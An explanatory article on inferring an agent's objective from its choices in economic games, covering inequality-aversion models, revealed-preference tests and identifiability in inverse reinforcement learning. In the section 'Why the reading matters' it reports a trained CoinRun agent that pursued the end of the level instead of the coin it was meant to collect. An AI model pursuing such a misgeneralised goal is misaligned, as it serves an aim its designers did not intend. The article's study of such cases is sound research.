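# Identifying an agent's objective from the outcomes of its allocations in economic games

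## Allocation games, outcomes and objectives

Economic games are short exercises with fixed rules, in which the participants' choices determine how much money each receives. Economists and psychologists have used them since the 1960s to study cooperation, bargaining and generosity, first with human players and more recently with AI systems. Many of these games end in an allocation, a division of money between the chooser and others. The usual notation puts the chooser's payoff first, so (6, 4) means $6 for the chooser and $4 for the other player.

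Players often choose equal or generous allocations, and researchers disagree about why. A player who gives away half may care about fairness, fear that the other player will reject a smaller offer, want the experimenter's approval, or have misread the instructions. The allocation is the same in every case, and inferring her objective from it starts with the rules of the game.

### Five games

In the dictator game, the dictator receives a sum such as $10 and decides how much to give a recipient, who starts with nothing and has no say. Giving $3 produces the outcome (7, 3). Bolton, Katok and Zwick (1998) point out in *Dictator game giving* that this is really a decision by one person.

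The ultimatum game adds a veto. A proposer offers part of the $10, and if the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. An offer of $4 therefore ends in (6, 4) or (0, 0). A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive amount, and a proposer who expects this and also cares only about money offers the smallest coin available.

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $3, and if both defect, each gets $1. If only one defects, the defector gets $5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn less when they both defect than when they both cooperate.

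In the public goods game, a group faces that conflict. Each of four players holds $10 and contributes some amount c to a pool that returns 40 cents per dollar to every player. Under the payoff rule in *From outcome-based to language-based preferences* (Capraro, Halpern and Perc, 2022), each player then receives 10 − c + 0.4 × (the sum of all contributions). Everyone ends with $16 if all contribute fully and with $10 if nobody contributes. If one player contributes nothing while the other three contribute fully, that player ends with $22 and the others with $12 each.

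In the trust game, an investor sends any part of $10 to a trustee, the experimenter triples that amount, and the trustee returns as much as she likes. If the investor sends everything, a trustee who returns half produces (15, 15), and one who returns nothing produces (0, 30).

### The finding behind the dispute

Arguments about motives rely mostly on the dictator game, because the recipient cannot retaliate, so a purely selfish dictator gives nothing. In a 2011 meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier experiments, Christoph Engel found that dictators gave 28.3% of the money on average and that 64% gave something. In *Are women more generous than men?*, Bilén, Dreber and Johannesson (2021) collected the raw data from 53 papers and found an average of 28.2% over 11,829 choices with an anonymous individual as the recipient. When the recipient was a charity, the average was 48.0%.

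Few dictators may actually give close to the average of 28%. Giving clusters at nothing and at half, and a population in which 56% of dictators split evenly while the rest kept everything would also average 28%. The average therefore cannot represent a single human objective, even without considering the givers' motives. Bilén and colleagues caution that dictators may give for reasons other than altruism, since the options on offer and the expected social norms both seem to affect the amounts.

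Ultimatum offers are higher still, averaging 40% in a 2004 meta-analysis by Oosterbeek and colleagues. Economists have attributed these same offers to different objectives. Samuelson (2004), in *Economic Theory and Experimental Economics*, recounts that Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze, who first ran the game, found an even split to be the most common proposal and concluded that players were acting mainly on considerations of fairness. Other economists, including Samuelson, still assume that players are self-interested and explain the offers by how players learn. In their account, the pressure to abandon generous offers can be so weak that a little noise keeps players far from the selfish prediction for a long time. Samuelson acknowledges that this explanation has a gap, because it is hard to say what a responder has left to learn in such a simple game.

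### Outcome, choice, menu and objective

Part of the disagreement comes from confusing four things that are distinct in these games, including the outcome and the choice. The outcome is the final allocation, and the choice is what the agent did to bring it about. In games with two active players, the outcome can be a poor guide to the choice. For example, if a proposer offers $1 out of $10 and the responder refuses, the outcome is (0, 0), which is perfectly equal, even though the proposer asked for (9, 1).

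The menu is the set of allocations the chooser could have picked. Capraro and colleagues describe an experiment by John List in which dictators held $10 and recipients $5, and the dictators could give away up to $5. About 70% gave something, with a peak at $2.50. List then added the option of taking $1 from the recipient. The peak at $2.50 disappeared and the most common choice became giving nothing, although only 20% of dictators took the dollar. An agent with a fixed ranking of allocations would not change her choice because of a new option that she declines. Engel had reported no significant effect of such take options. Zhang and Ortmann reanalysed his data in 2014. According to FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in an online register of reproductions, they confirmed his study except on this point, finding that the take option clearly lowers giving.

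The menu a player is choosing from is not always obvious. In an "impunity" game run by Bolton and Zwick, the first player divides $4 either equally or in her own favour. If the split is unequal, she keeps her share even if the second player refuses. Over the last five of ten rounds, every first player chose the unequal split, whether it left the other player $1.80 or 20 cents. By contrast, in an ordinary $10 dictator game run by Forsythe and colleagues, 79% gave something and 20% gave half. One early suspicion was that the difference arose because the impunity game offered only two options. But after a later experiment designed to find the cause, Bolton and colleagues concluded that dictators decide how much to give based on the money available over the whole session, not game by game, which would make the menu larger than the one in any single game.

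An agent's objective is what it is trying to achieve through its choices, and it can be recognized by how those choices change when the means of achieving it change. A dictator who wants equality gives half when an even split would produce equality, and gives less once she learns that the recipient already has money. A single choice cannot show this pattern because it depends on what the agent would do across many sets of options.

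### Money and utility

The rules of an economic experiment can specify how much money each combination of choices pays, but not the players' utilities. Capraro and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that these "games" are therefore not quite games in the technical sense. A utility function scores allocations, with higher scores for those the agent prefers. Utility matches money when the score is the agent's own payoff, but when the score includes the other player's payoff, the two differ, and the players may face a different game from the one the money payoffs define.

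Suppose a player in the prisoner's dilemma above has a utility equal to the sum of the two payoffs. Against a cooperator, she gets 6 by cooperating and 5 by defecting; against a defector, she gets 5 by cooperating and 2 by defecting. Cooperation is better whatever the other player does, so she faces no dilemma. Cooperating maximises her utility, but an observer who counts only her own dollars would see it as a sacrifice or a mistake.

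So generous choices are not evidence that people fail to maximise. Samuelson reports an experiment in which Andreoni and Miller varied how much a recipient gained for each unit of money the dictator gave up. Most subjects chose consistently enough across the rates for a stable utility function to describe their choices, although some of them plainly cared about more than money for themselves. But a utility function over payoffs alone may not be enough. Flage (2025), in *Taking games*, pooled 39 experiments and found dictators more generous when they took money from a recipient than when they gave it, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The possible final allocations can be identical in the two versions, in which case a utility function that depends only on final payoffs has to predict identical choices.

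### Testing for a byproduct

Equality is a byproduct of a choice when the agent produces it without aiming at it. This is the case if the agent would have made the same choice even if that choice had not produced equality, with everything else the agent cares about held fixed.

Suppose an agent can press Left, which pays (5, 5), or Right, which pays (4, 3). An agent that wants the most money for itself presses Left. So does one that wants the largest total, and so does an inequality-averse one that will give up $1 to narrow the gap between the players by $3. An experimenter can change what Left pays without changing Right.

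| Left pays | Right pays | Own payoff | Total payoff | Inequality-averse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | (4, 3) | Left | Left | Left |
| (5, 1) | (4, 3) | Left | Right | Right |
| (2, 8) | (4, 3) | Right | Left | Right |

The second row tests the agent that wants money for itself, because Left still pays it $5 but no longer gives equal payoffs. The agent still presses Left, so equality was a byproduct. The third row tests the agent that wants the largest total, because the total from Left stays at $10. That agent still presses Left too. The inequality-averse agent cares about both its own payoff and the gap between payoffs. In the second row, Left pays it the same amount but the payoffs are unequal, and it switches to Right, which shows that it had been aiming at equality.

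An experimenter must already have some idea of what the agent might care about to know what to hold fixed. One who ran only the second row would see two of the agents switch and might conclude that both value equality, when one had switched only because the total fell from $10 to $6.

### Two objectives at once

The test runs into worse trouble with an agent that has more than one sufficient reason. Say a dictator must choose between (5, 5) and (7, 3), so that equality costs her $2. Equality is worth $3 to her, and the good opinion of an onlooker, which she gets only by sharing, is worth another $3. Take the onlooker away and she still shares, since $3 exceeds $2. Bring the onlooker back and take away the equality, and she still shares. Both of her aims now pass as byproducts, and she had no others. (Had each been worth only $1.50, removing either would have changed her choice and the test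 would have worked.)

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, meet the same problem in a story about a man who plants a bomb because he wants two people dead, either death being reason enough. Their repair is to test sets of features. Let a be the action taken and a′ an alternative. A set of features O qualifies if

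expected utility of a ≤ expected utility of a′ with O fixed as a would have left it

and if no smaller set inside O satisfies the same inequality. The agent intends to affect every feature that belongs to such a set. For the dictator, sharing is worth 5 + 3 + 3 = 11. Keeping $7 with equality somehow guaranteed is worth 10, which is not enough to tempt her, and the same goes for keeping $7 with the onlooker's approval guaranteed. With both guaranteed, keeping is worth 13. The pair qualifies, neither member does alone, and both count as aims. The ban on smaller sets keeps out idle side effects.

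The answer still depends on which alternatives a′ the analyst considers. In another of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a philanthropist who values schools and clinics equally picks a programme that supports five schools and four clinics over one that supports two schools and five clinics. If his choice is compared with every alternative, he counts as intending to help only the schools, but if it is compared only with doing nothing, he counts as intending to help both. They leave the analyst to choose and defend the comparison set, often by using the default action. In allocation games, a claim about a player's objective therefore always includes a claim about what she might otherwise have done.

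Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, build on this account and apply it to AI systems. In their basic example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would still have wanted the fire if the car was going to be destroyed anyway, but not if he was going to get the insurance money anyway. They also prove that, under their definition, an agent cannot intentionally cause an outcome that would have been the same whatever it did. They say Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intending a particular outcome gets this case wrong. So if every option on a menu is an equal split, no one choosing among them is aiming for equality.

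Because nobody can inspect an AI system's utility function directly, Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version of their definition: guarantee an outcome in advance and see whether the agent changes what it does. They show that this test is sure to match the definition based on the agent's own beliefs and utility if the agent always does what is best for its objective and changes its behaviour only when it strictly gains by doing so. Otherwise the test can go wrong, as one of their own examples shows. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, translated a French text containing instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. The added sentence probably drew attention to what the text was about, but the test, taken literally, implies that GPT-4 had been aiming to teach him. Telling a dictator that the recipient has already been paid could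 produce a similar error if the dictator also takes the remark as a hint about what the experimenter expects.

### Why the reading matters

Telling two objectives apart matters because they seldom produce the same choices in every game. In the plain $10 dictator game, every split adds up to $10, so a dictator who wants the largest total has no reason to prefer one split to another and may well halve the money, just as a dictator who wants equality does. If the experimenter triples whatever the dictator gives, the dictator who wants the largest total gives all $10, leaving the recipient with $30 and the dictator with nothing, while the dictator who wants equality gives $2.50, leaving each with $7.50.

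Ward and colleagues discuss an agent that Di Langosco and colleagues trained on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs through a level to collect a coin. In the standard version the coin is always at the far right, so the agent's reliable success in reaching it fitted a goal of getting coins and a goal of getting to the end of the level equally well. When the researchers put the coin directly in front of the agent, it carried on to the end of the level. A second agent, trained on levels with coins in many different places, went for the coin wherever it was.

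## Listing the objectives that fit an outcome

Two goals fitted everything the first CoinRun agent did until the researchers moved the coin. More than two goals fit an even split of $10, and to count them, an analyst has to define each one precisely enough to score every allocation on the menu. Economists have already supplied most of the formulas. Below, x is the chooser's own payoff and y is the other player's.

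### The candidates as formulas

Self-interest is U = x, the total-payoff objective is U = x + y, and maximin is U = min(x, y), the smaller of the two payoffs. A chooser who values the other player's money at a fixed rate has U = x + ay. She is altruistic if a is positive. If a is negative, she is spiteful and may pay to make the other player poorer.

Inequality aversion needs a measure of the gap between the players. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed

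U = x − α·max(y − x, 0) − β·max(x − y, 0)

The penalty for each dollar of the gap is α when the chooser is behind and β when she is ahead. With β = 0.5, a chooser who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and handing it over, because the transfer costs her $1 and closes the gap by $2. With β = 1, she would throw a dollar away just to reduce her lead. Fehr and Schmidt find that implausible and require β to be below 1. They set no upper limit on α. At α = 4, a chooser who is behind will give up a dollar if doing so takes $1.25 from the other player. They also assume that β is never larger than α and never negative, although they believe that some people enjoy being ahead.

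Charness and Rabin (2002), in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, used weights on the other player's payoff instead of penalties:

U = (1 − ρ)x + ρy if the chooser is ahead

U = (1 − σ)x + σy if the chooser is behind

Several of the other candidates correspond to particular values of these two weights. If both are 0, the formula reduces to self-interest, and if both are 1/2, it equals half the total payoff. Setting ρ = 1 and σ = 0 gives maximin, and setting ρ = β and σ = −α gives Fehr and Schmidt's formula. A competitive player, who wants to be as far ahead as possible, has weights of zero or less, with σ no higher than ρ. Charness and Rabin favour positive weights with ρ above σ, which they call social-welfare preferences. A chooser with these weights wants more money for both players, especially for whoever has less. Their full formula also lowers both weights when the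 other player has misbehaved, which a recipient in a dictator game has no chance to do.

The product of the payoffs, U = xy, also favours balance, since an extra dollar for one player adds more to the score the more the other player has. It is closely related to a formula that Andreoni and Miller fitted to their dictators' choices, which Capraro and colleagues give as

U = (ax^r + (1 − a)y^r)^(1/r)

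Here a is the weight on the chooser's own payoff, and r controls how readily she trades one player's money for the other's. With a = 1/2, the formula equals half the total payoff when r = 1, approaches the smaller payoff (which maximin maximizes) as r falls towards minus infinity, and approaches the square root of xy as r goes to 0. The square root of xy ranks allocations in the same order as the product xy.

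"Give half" is a rule for acting and assigns no scores at all. A dictator who follows it need not compare any allocations.

### An even split of $10, worked in full

Suppose a dictator gives away g out of $10, so the outcome is (10 − g, g). A self-interested dictator maximizes 10 − g, so she gives nothing. A dictator who maximizes the total payoff is indifferent, because the total is $10 whatever she gives. A maximin dictator maximizes the smaller payoff, which is g up to a gift of $5 and 10 − g beyond it, so she gives $5. A dictator who maximizes the product of the payoffs also gives $5, because g(10 − g) = 25 − (g − 5)².

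For a Fehr-Schmidt dictator, consider first the gifts up to half. She is ahead by 10 − 2g, and her utility is

U = 10 − g − β(10 − 2g) = 10(1 − β) + (2β − 1)g

Each dollar she gives, up to half, changes her utility by 2β − 1. If β is above 1/2, she gives until the payoffs are equal. If β is below 1/2, she gives nothing, and at exactly 1/2 she is indifferent between all gifts from nothing to half. She never gives more than half, because each dollar beyond that leaves her further behind the recipient and lowers her utility by 1 + 2α. A Charness-Rabin dictator's utility changes by 2ρ − 1 per dollar up to half and 2σ − 1 per dollar after that, so she gives $5 if ρ is above 1/2 and σ is below it.

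The table scores five of the possible splits. Scores are comparable only within a row.

| Objective | (10, 0) | (7, 3) | (5, 5) | (3, 7) | (0, 10) | Gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | 10 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 0 | $0 |
| Competitive, ρ = −0.2, σ = −0.4 | 12 | 7.8 | 5 | 1.4 | −4 | $0 |
| Fehr-Schmidt, α = 0.8, β = 0.3 | 7 | 5.8 | 5 | −0.2 | −8 | $0 |
| Fehr-Schmidt, α = 0.8, β = 0.6 | 4 | 4.6 | 5 | −0.2 | −8 | $5 |
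| Charness-Rabin, ρ = 0.6, σ = 0.3 | 4 | 4.6 | 5 | 4.2 | 3 | $5 |
| Maximin | 0 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 0 | $5 |
| Product | 0 | 21 | 25 | 21 | 0 | $5 |
| Total payoff | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | any |
| "Give half" | – | – | – | – | – | $5 |

Six of the nine rows allow (5, 5). This outcome rules out self-interest, competitiveness and weak inequality aversion, at least for a dictator who makes no mistakes. It also nearly rules out altruism at a fixed rate, because a dictator with U = x + ay keeps everything if a is below 1 and gives everything away if a is above 1. But it cannot distinguish the dictator with β = 0.6 from the one with ρ = 0.6 and σ = 0.3, because their scores match at every split that leaves the dictator ahead or level. They differ only when the other person has more. The first would then pay to reduce that person's payoff and the second would not, but neither has any reason to choose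 a split that leaves her behind.

Fehr and Schmidt's formula predicts that a dictator will give either nothing or half, unless her β is exactly 1/2. In the experiment by Forsythe and colleagues, however, about 60% of dictators gave something in between. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge this problem and suggest letting the penalty for being ahead grow faster as the gap widens. If the penalty is one-sixteenth of the square of the gap, for instance, the dictator's best gift is $3. But with a squared penalty, she never gives exactly half if she can divide the money finely enough, because the penalty is almost flat near equality and the last few cents are worth more to her than closing the gap. Whether a dictator who gives half counts as inequality-averse therefore depends partly on the penalty formula the analyst picked.

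### What a choice reveals

If the dictator can give any whole number of dollars, she has eleven options. Choosing (5, 5) shows that, by her own standards, it is at least as good as each of the other ten. It may be no better than them, so the total-payoff dictator stays on the list. The choice also doesn't show how much better (5, 5) is, if it is better, or anything about allocations she wasn't offered, such as (6, 6) or (8, 5).

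Even this limited conclusion assumes that she chose the option she preferred and knew what each option would bring. In an ultimatum game, the proposer does not know which offers will be accepted. Self-interest can then again explain an offer of half, because a selfish proposer will offer half if she expects lower offers to be rejected.

In terms of Charness and Rabin's weights, the ten comparisons reduce to ρ ≥ 1/2 and σ ≤ 1/2. Every pair of weights in that region fits the choice, including those for total payoff (at the region's corner), maximin, and Fehr-Schmidt with any α. Playing the same game a hundred more times with a dictator who makes no errors would not shrink the region. Economists call this partial identification, meaning that even unlimited data of a given kind narrow the objectives only to a set, not to a single one.

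Varying the menu narrows the set of objectives that fit, but consistent choices alone do not identify a formula. *Heterogeneity in Altruistic Distributional Preferences between Individuals and Subject Pools* reports that, in Andreoni and Miller's experiment, the choices of more than 98% of the 176 student dictators fitted a stable utility function, though not the same one for all of them. Capraro and colleagues report that 22.7% of the dictators matched self-interest perfectly, 14.2% matched maximin, and 6.2% matched the total-payoff objective. For the remaining 57%, Andreoni and Miller estimated a and r and found three clusters, labelled weakly selfish, weakly Rawlsian (leaning towards maximin) and weakly utilitarian (leaning towards the total). If they divided $10 at a one-for-one price, dictators with the estimated values would give about $0.47, $3.84 and $2.84 respectively.

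A candidate objective can also fit well because it rules out few choices. In Charness and Rabin's dictator games, social-welfare preferences were consistent with 224 of 232 choices, or 97%, against 75% for inequality aversion and 68% for self-interest. But in 170 of the 232 choices, either option was consistent with some weights in the social-welfare range, so those choices could not count against the theory. In the other 62, only one option was consistent with it, and participants chose that option 54 times, or 87%. Inequality aversion permitted only one option in 106 choices, and participants chose it in 46% of them. Social-welfare preferences still fit better, but on far less evidence than the 97% suggests. Charness and Rabin make a similar criticism of the experiments behind the inequality-aversion models. In many of those games, the only plausible way to depart from self-interest also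 reduced inequality, so the results could hardly have contradicted the models.

### Recovering a reward from behaviour

Machine learning researchers have studied the same problem for agents that make many decisions in sequence. In reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each state the agent can be in. An algorithm then searches for the policy, a rule for which action to take in each state, that collects the most reward over time. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from an observed policy. A dictator game is a very small case of this problem, with one decision and eleven actions that each lead to an allocation, and the reward function corresponds to the utility function.

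Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result as a condition that must hold for every action a:

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

R lists the reward in each state, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the long-run value of each state to an agent that follows policy π. P_π and P_a contain the probabilities of moving from each state to the next under the policy and under action a. The condition requires that the agent could not gain in any state by switching from its chosen action to a. It has the same form as the dictator's ten comparisons, and the reward functions that satisfy it fill a region.

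Amin and Singh give three reasons why the region never shrinks to one reward function. One is that a constant reward makes every behaviour optimal, since nothing the agent does changes what it gets. No experiment can rule out a constant reward, because an indifferent agent might happen to behave exactly like one with a goal. The total-payoff dictator is indifferent in the $10 game, where all her options score 10, but she would not be indifferent on a menu with unequal totals.

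Rescaling or shifting an agent's rewards also leaves its behaviour unchanged. An agent with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four states acts the same as one with rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh regard these as one objective written in different units.

The remaining reason is that two different objectives can share an optimal policy. In Amin and Singh's example, an agent in a maze always takes a shortest route to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square, y, is worth a little too, and the agent passes through it whenever a shortest route allows. Both explanations fit the agent's behavior in the first maze. After moving the walls, the observer learns that y is rewarding, and that the agent prefers y when it is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11 steps away.

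### Groups that a data source cannot separate

Different kinds of data leave different ambiguities. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) describes a data source as a function f that maps a reward function to the data it would produce. Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ belong to the same group if f(R₁) = f(R₂). Even with unlimited data from that source, an analyst can only identify the group that contains the true reward function. That is enough if every reward function in the group gives the same answer to her question, because she can then use any of them.

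An agent that always acts optimally leaves large groups, because its behaviour shows which actions are best and not by how much. An agent that makes errors can reveal more. Skalse and colleagues analyse the standard model of a noisy chooser, in which the odds of choosing A over B are

P(A) / P(B) = exp(λ[U(A) − U(B)])

where λ is the choice precision, or how reliably the agent picks the better option. A dictator who always takes (5, 5) over (7, 3) reveals only her ranking. One who takes it 73% of the time also reveals the size of the difference, which is 1 divided by λ. This extra information depends heavily on the errors having exactly the assumed form, as Skalse and colleagues warn, and an analyst who does not know λ still cannot tell a strong preference from a steady hand.

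Listing the objectives that fit an outcome requires some assumption about how objectives lead to choices. Without one, we couldn't rule out that a dictator who gives half hates equality and chooses badly every time. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the usual assumptions are much simpler than real human behaviour, and that no model of that behaviour will ever be entirely accurate.

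Most of this theory assumes that an agent discounts future rewards at a constant rate. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2025) considers agents who discount differently, such as someone who divides a reward t steps away by 1 + t. Suppose buying a gym membership gives her a reward of −1, exercising one step later gives −16, and the benefit one step after that gives 30. Beforehand, the plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so she buys the membership. Once she is at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so she goes home. The paper proves that the behaviour of such agents is generally not enough to determine which policy would be optimal for them. This difficulty affects games with payments spread over weeks, but not those with a single immediate payment.

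### When the observer chooses the environment

Amin and Singh conclude that an observer who could build any environment from a fixed set of states could learn everything about the agent's reward except its units. This holds if the reward is not constant and the agent always acts optimally.

The observer first has the agent choose between pairs of states until she finds the best and the worst, which she scores 1 and 0. For each other state, she then offers the agent a choice between staying in that state for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst. She lowers the chance of the best state if the agent prefers the gamble and raises it if the agent prefers the certain state, halving the range of possible scores each time. The state's score is the chance at which the agent is indifferent. Suppose a dictator's favourite allocation is (10, 0) and least favourite is (0, 10). If the dictator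 is indifferent between (5, 5) and a gamble with an 80% chance of (10, 0) and a 20% chance of (0, 10), then (5, 5) scores 0.8. Ten halvings fix a score to within about a thousandth. Because the observer can test all the states in the same environment, the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states.

Amin and Singh do not think any real observer has this much control, so they also study one who can only put up walls in a maze. Their maze has 100 squares, of which one is worth 10, five are worth 1, and the rest are worth nothing. When the observer used a single maze, the best of the many methods they tried was off by more than 5 on the square it got most wrong. For an observer who can use several mazes, they propose choosing each new one to reduce the set of remaining reward functions as much as possible in the worst case. They prove that this needs only slightly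 more mazes than the best possible strategy. In allocation games, the observer would choose menus instead of walls.

### Which ambiguities matter in a new game

Skalse and Abate distinguish between imitating an agent and learning what motivates it. For imitation, any reward function that reproduces the behaviour is enough. An analyst who only wants to predict the next plain $10 dictator game can likewise use any of maximin, the product and "give half".

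Changing the units of an objective never changes the agent's choices, but other differences between objectives can matter when outcomes depend on chance. For example, the product xy and its square root rank all certain allocations identically. They can still lead to different choices when the agent must choose between (3, 3) for certain and a coin flip between (5, 5) and (0, 0). Under the product, the certain option scores 9 and the flip averages 12.5, so the agent takes the flip. Under the square root, the scores are 3 and 2.5, so it takes the certain option.

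Chance can hide even larger differences between objectives. Skalse and colleagues prove that if rewards depend on where an action leads, a reward function learned in one environment may be almost completely unconstrained in another where the same actions have different consequences. For example, suppose an agent is indifferent between taking (5, 5) and pressing a button that pays (10, 0) or (0, 10) with equal probability. The agent may care only about its own payoff, only about the other player's, or about the average of the two, because each objective values both options at 5. If the button instead pays (10, 0) nine times out of ten and (0, 10) otherwise, it is worth 9 to the first agent, 1 to the second and 5 to the third. The first agent then presses the button, the second takes (5, 5), and the third remains indifferent.

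Dictators who gave half can also choose differently from one another in a game without chance. If they are responders in an ultimatum game and are offered $2 out of $10, accepting gives (2, 8) and refusing gives (0, 0). The Fehr-Schmidt player with α = 0.8 values acceptance at 2 − 0.8 × 6 = −2.8 and refuses. The Charness-Rabin player with σ = 0.3 values it at 3.8 and accepts, as do the maximin, product and total-payoff players. The rule "give half" doesn't specify how to respond to an offer.

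If we knew α, we could predict whether the first of these players accepts the $2, but we couldn't explain the choice. Fehr and Schmidt leave open whether α is positive because people dislike the gap in payoffs or because they resent the intention they read into a low offer. Two responders could have the same α for these different reasons. Both would refuse $2 from a proposer who chose to offer it, but only the one who dislikes the gap would refuse if a random draw had set the offer.

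## Choosing menus that separate the objectives

In the plain $10 game, a dictator gives $5 whether the aim is to give half the money, equalize payoffs or maximize the product of payoffs. To find out which aim the dictator has, an experimenter has to change the game so that each aim leads to a different gift.

### Pulling the candidates apart

Suppose the dictator has 10 tokens worth $1 each to her, and the recipient already has $4. Each token she gives is worth $4 to the recipient, so a gift of g tokens produces the dollar payoffs (10 − g, 4 + 4g).

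A self-interested dictator gives nothing. A maximin dictator gives 1.2 tokens, which solves 10 − g = 4 + 4g and leaves both players with $8.80. A dictator who maximizes the product of the payoffs, 4(10 − g)(1 + g), gives 4.5, and one who follows "give half" gives 5. A dictator who maximizes the total payoff, 14 + 3g, gives all 10 and ends with $0 while the recipient gets $44.

Each token that a Fehr-Schmidt dictator gives costs her $1 and narrows her lead over the recipient by $5, until their payoffs are equal at 1.2 tokens. She gives that amount if β, her penalty for being ahead, is above 1/5. The threshold in the plain game was 1/2, so a dictator with β = 0.3 keeps everything in that game but equalizes payoffs in this one.

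The table shows why the experimenter needs both changes to the plain game.

| Objective | Plain game | Recipient starts with $4 | Gifts multiplied by 4 | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fehr-Schmidt, α = 0.8, β = 0.6 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Maximin | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Product | 5 | 3 | 5 | 4.5 |
| "Give half" | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Charness-Rabin, ρ = 0.6, σ = 0.3 | 5 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
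| Total payoff | any | any | 10 | 10 |

Maximizing the product of the payoffs leads to the same gift as maximin when the recipient starts with money but gifts aren't multiplied, and to the same gift as "give half" when gifts are multiplied but the recipient starts with nothing. Even with both changes, the product-maximizing gift and "give half" differ by only half a token, so a dictator who rounds could be following either. Starting the recipient at $8 would lower the product-maximizing gift to 4 tokens, but it would also lower the equalizing gift to 0.4, which is hard to tell from nothing.

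A gift of all 10 tokens is also ambiguous. The Charness-Rabin dictator in the table gives everything because a fourfold return outweighs her dislike of falling behind. If each token were worth only $2 to the recipient, she would stop giving once their payoffs were equal, while the total-payoff dictator would still give everything.

Maximin and strong inequality aversion predict the same choice in every column. Their predictions differ only when the more equal allocation gives the poorer player less, as in a choice between (5, 5) and (6, 9). A maximin chooser takes (6, 9) because its smaller payoff is 6 rather than 5. A Fehr-Schmidt chooser values (6, 9) at 6 − 3α, where α is her penalty for each dollar she is behind, so she takes (5, 5) if α is above 1/3. A competitive player may also take (5, 5), but she would have given nothing in the token game. Someone who takes (6, 9) may still have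 a small α, which the experimenter can detect by raising the other player's $9. At (6, 16), anyone with α above 1/10 prefers (5, 5).

*Inequality Aversion, Efficiency, and Maximin Preferences in Simple Distribution Experiments* (Engelmann and Strobel, 2004) uses the same device with three players. The chooser, whose payoff is listed first, picks between (8, 9, 4) and (8, 8, 8). Picking (8, 8, 8) fits inequality aversion, maximin and maximizing total payoff. The paper then adds (10, 11, 9), which gives all three players more than either of the other options. Now only a chooser who dislikes inequality has a reason to stay with (8, 8, 8).

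### Varying the price of giving

Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, repeatedly changed the value of gifts for the same person. They gave 176 economics students eight problems each, and 34 of those students three more. Each problem had 40 to 100 tokens to divide. A token was worth 1 to 4 points to whoever received it, often a different number for each player. One randomly chosen problem paid money, at 10 cents a point.

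Two of the problems had 40 tokens. In the first, a token was worth 3 points to the dictator and 1 to the recipient, and in the second the values were reversed. A maximin dictator passes 30 tokens in the first and 10 in the second, because each gift leaves both players with 30 points. A total-payoff dictator passes none in the first and all 40 in the second. Moving from the first problem to the second therefore lowers the maximin dictator's gift and raises the total-payoff dictator's. The students passed 8.0 tokens on average in the first problem and 12.8 in the second, but these averages mix people who moved in opposite directions.

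Andreoni and Miller first tested whether each student's choices fitted any utility function, using the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP). If a student chooses A when she could have had B, she reveals that she likes A at least as much as B. If she also chooses B over C, she indirectly reveals that she likes A at least as much as C. Under GARP, if her choices reveal this about A and C, directly or through a chain of any length, she must not choose C from a budget that would have covered A with something left over.

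Two budgets are enough for a violation. Suppose a student passes 35 of the 40 tokens when giving is expensive, which produces (15, 35). She could have passed 28 and produced (36, 28), which is better for both players than (35, 15). When giving is cheap, she passes 5 and produces (35, 15). She could have passed 20 and produced (20, 60), which is better for both players than (15, 35). If she values money for both players, her first choice implies that she prefers (15, 35) to (35, 15), and her second implies the reverse. No utility function that rises with both payoffs is consistent with both choices.

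Eighteen of the 176 students violated GARP or a related axiom, and for 14 of them an arbitrarily small change in a choice removed the GARP violations. Only three had serious violations, meaning roughly that Andreoni and Miller would have had to shrink the budgets by more than 5% to remove the contradictions. The test was hard to pass by luck, since when they simulated 50,000 students choosing at random, 78% violated the axioms on the eight problems and 95% on the eleven.

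### What a consistent chooser has shown

A student who passes the GARP test is very unlikely to have chosen at random, but passing doesn't identify her objective. Choices satisfy GARP exactly when some well-behaved utility function could have produced them, and a person's choices can meet that condition even if she doesn't care about what the function measures.

A dictator who always passes half her tokens out of habit never violates GARP, and maximizing the product of the payoffs would lead to the same choices on all eleven budgets. An analyst might conclude that she wants balanced payoffs, even though any balance is a byproduct of her habit. The analyst cannot detect this mistake with these budgets because the recipient always starts with nothing. If he started with some money, a dictator who cares about the product would pass less than half her tokens, while one acting from habit would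 still pass half.

Some of the 40 students who kept everything may also have put some weight on the recipient's payoff. A dictator with U = x + 0.3y keeps everything on all eight problems, because giving up one point gets the recipient at most three, which add only 0.9 to U. Andreoni and Miller acknowledge that some apparently selfish students might have given at prices outside the range they tested.

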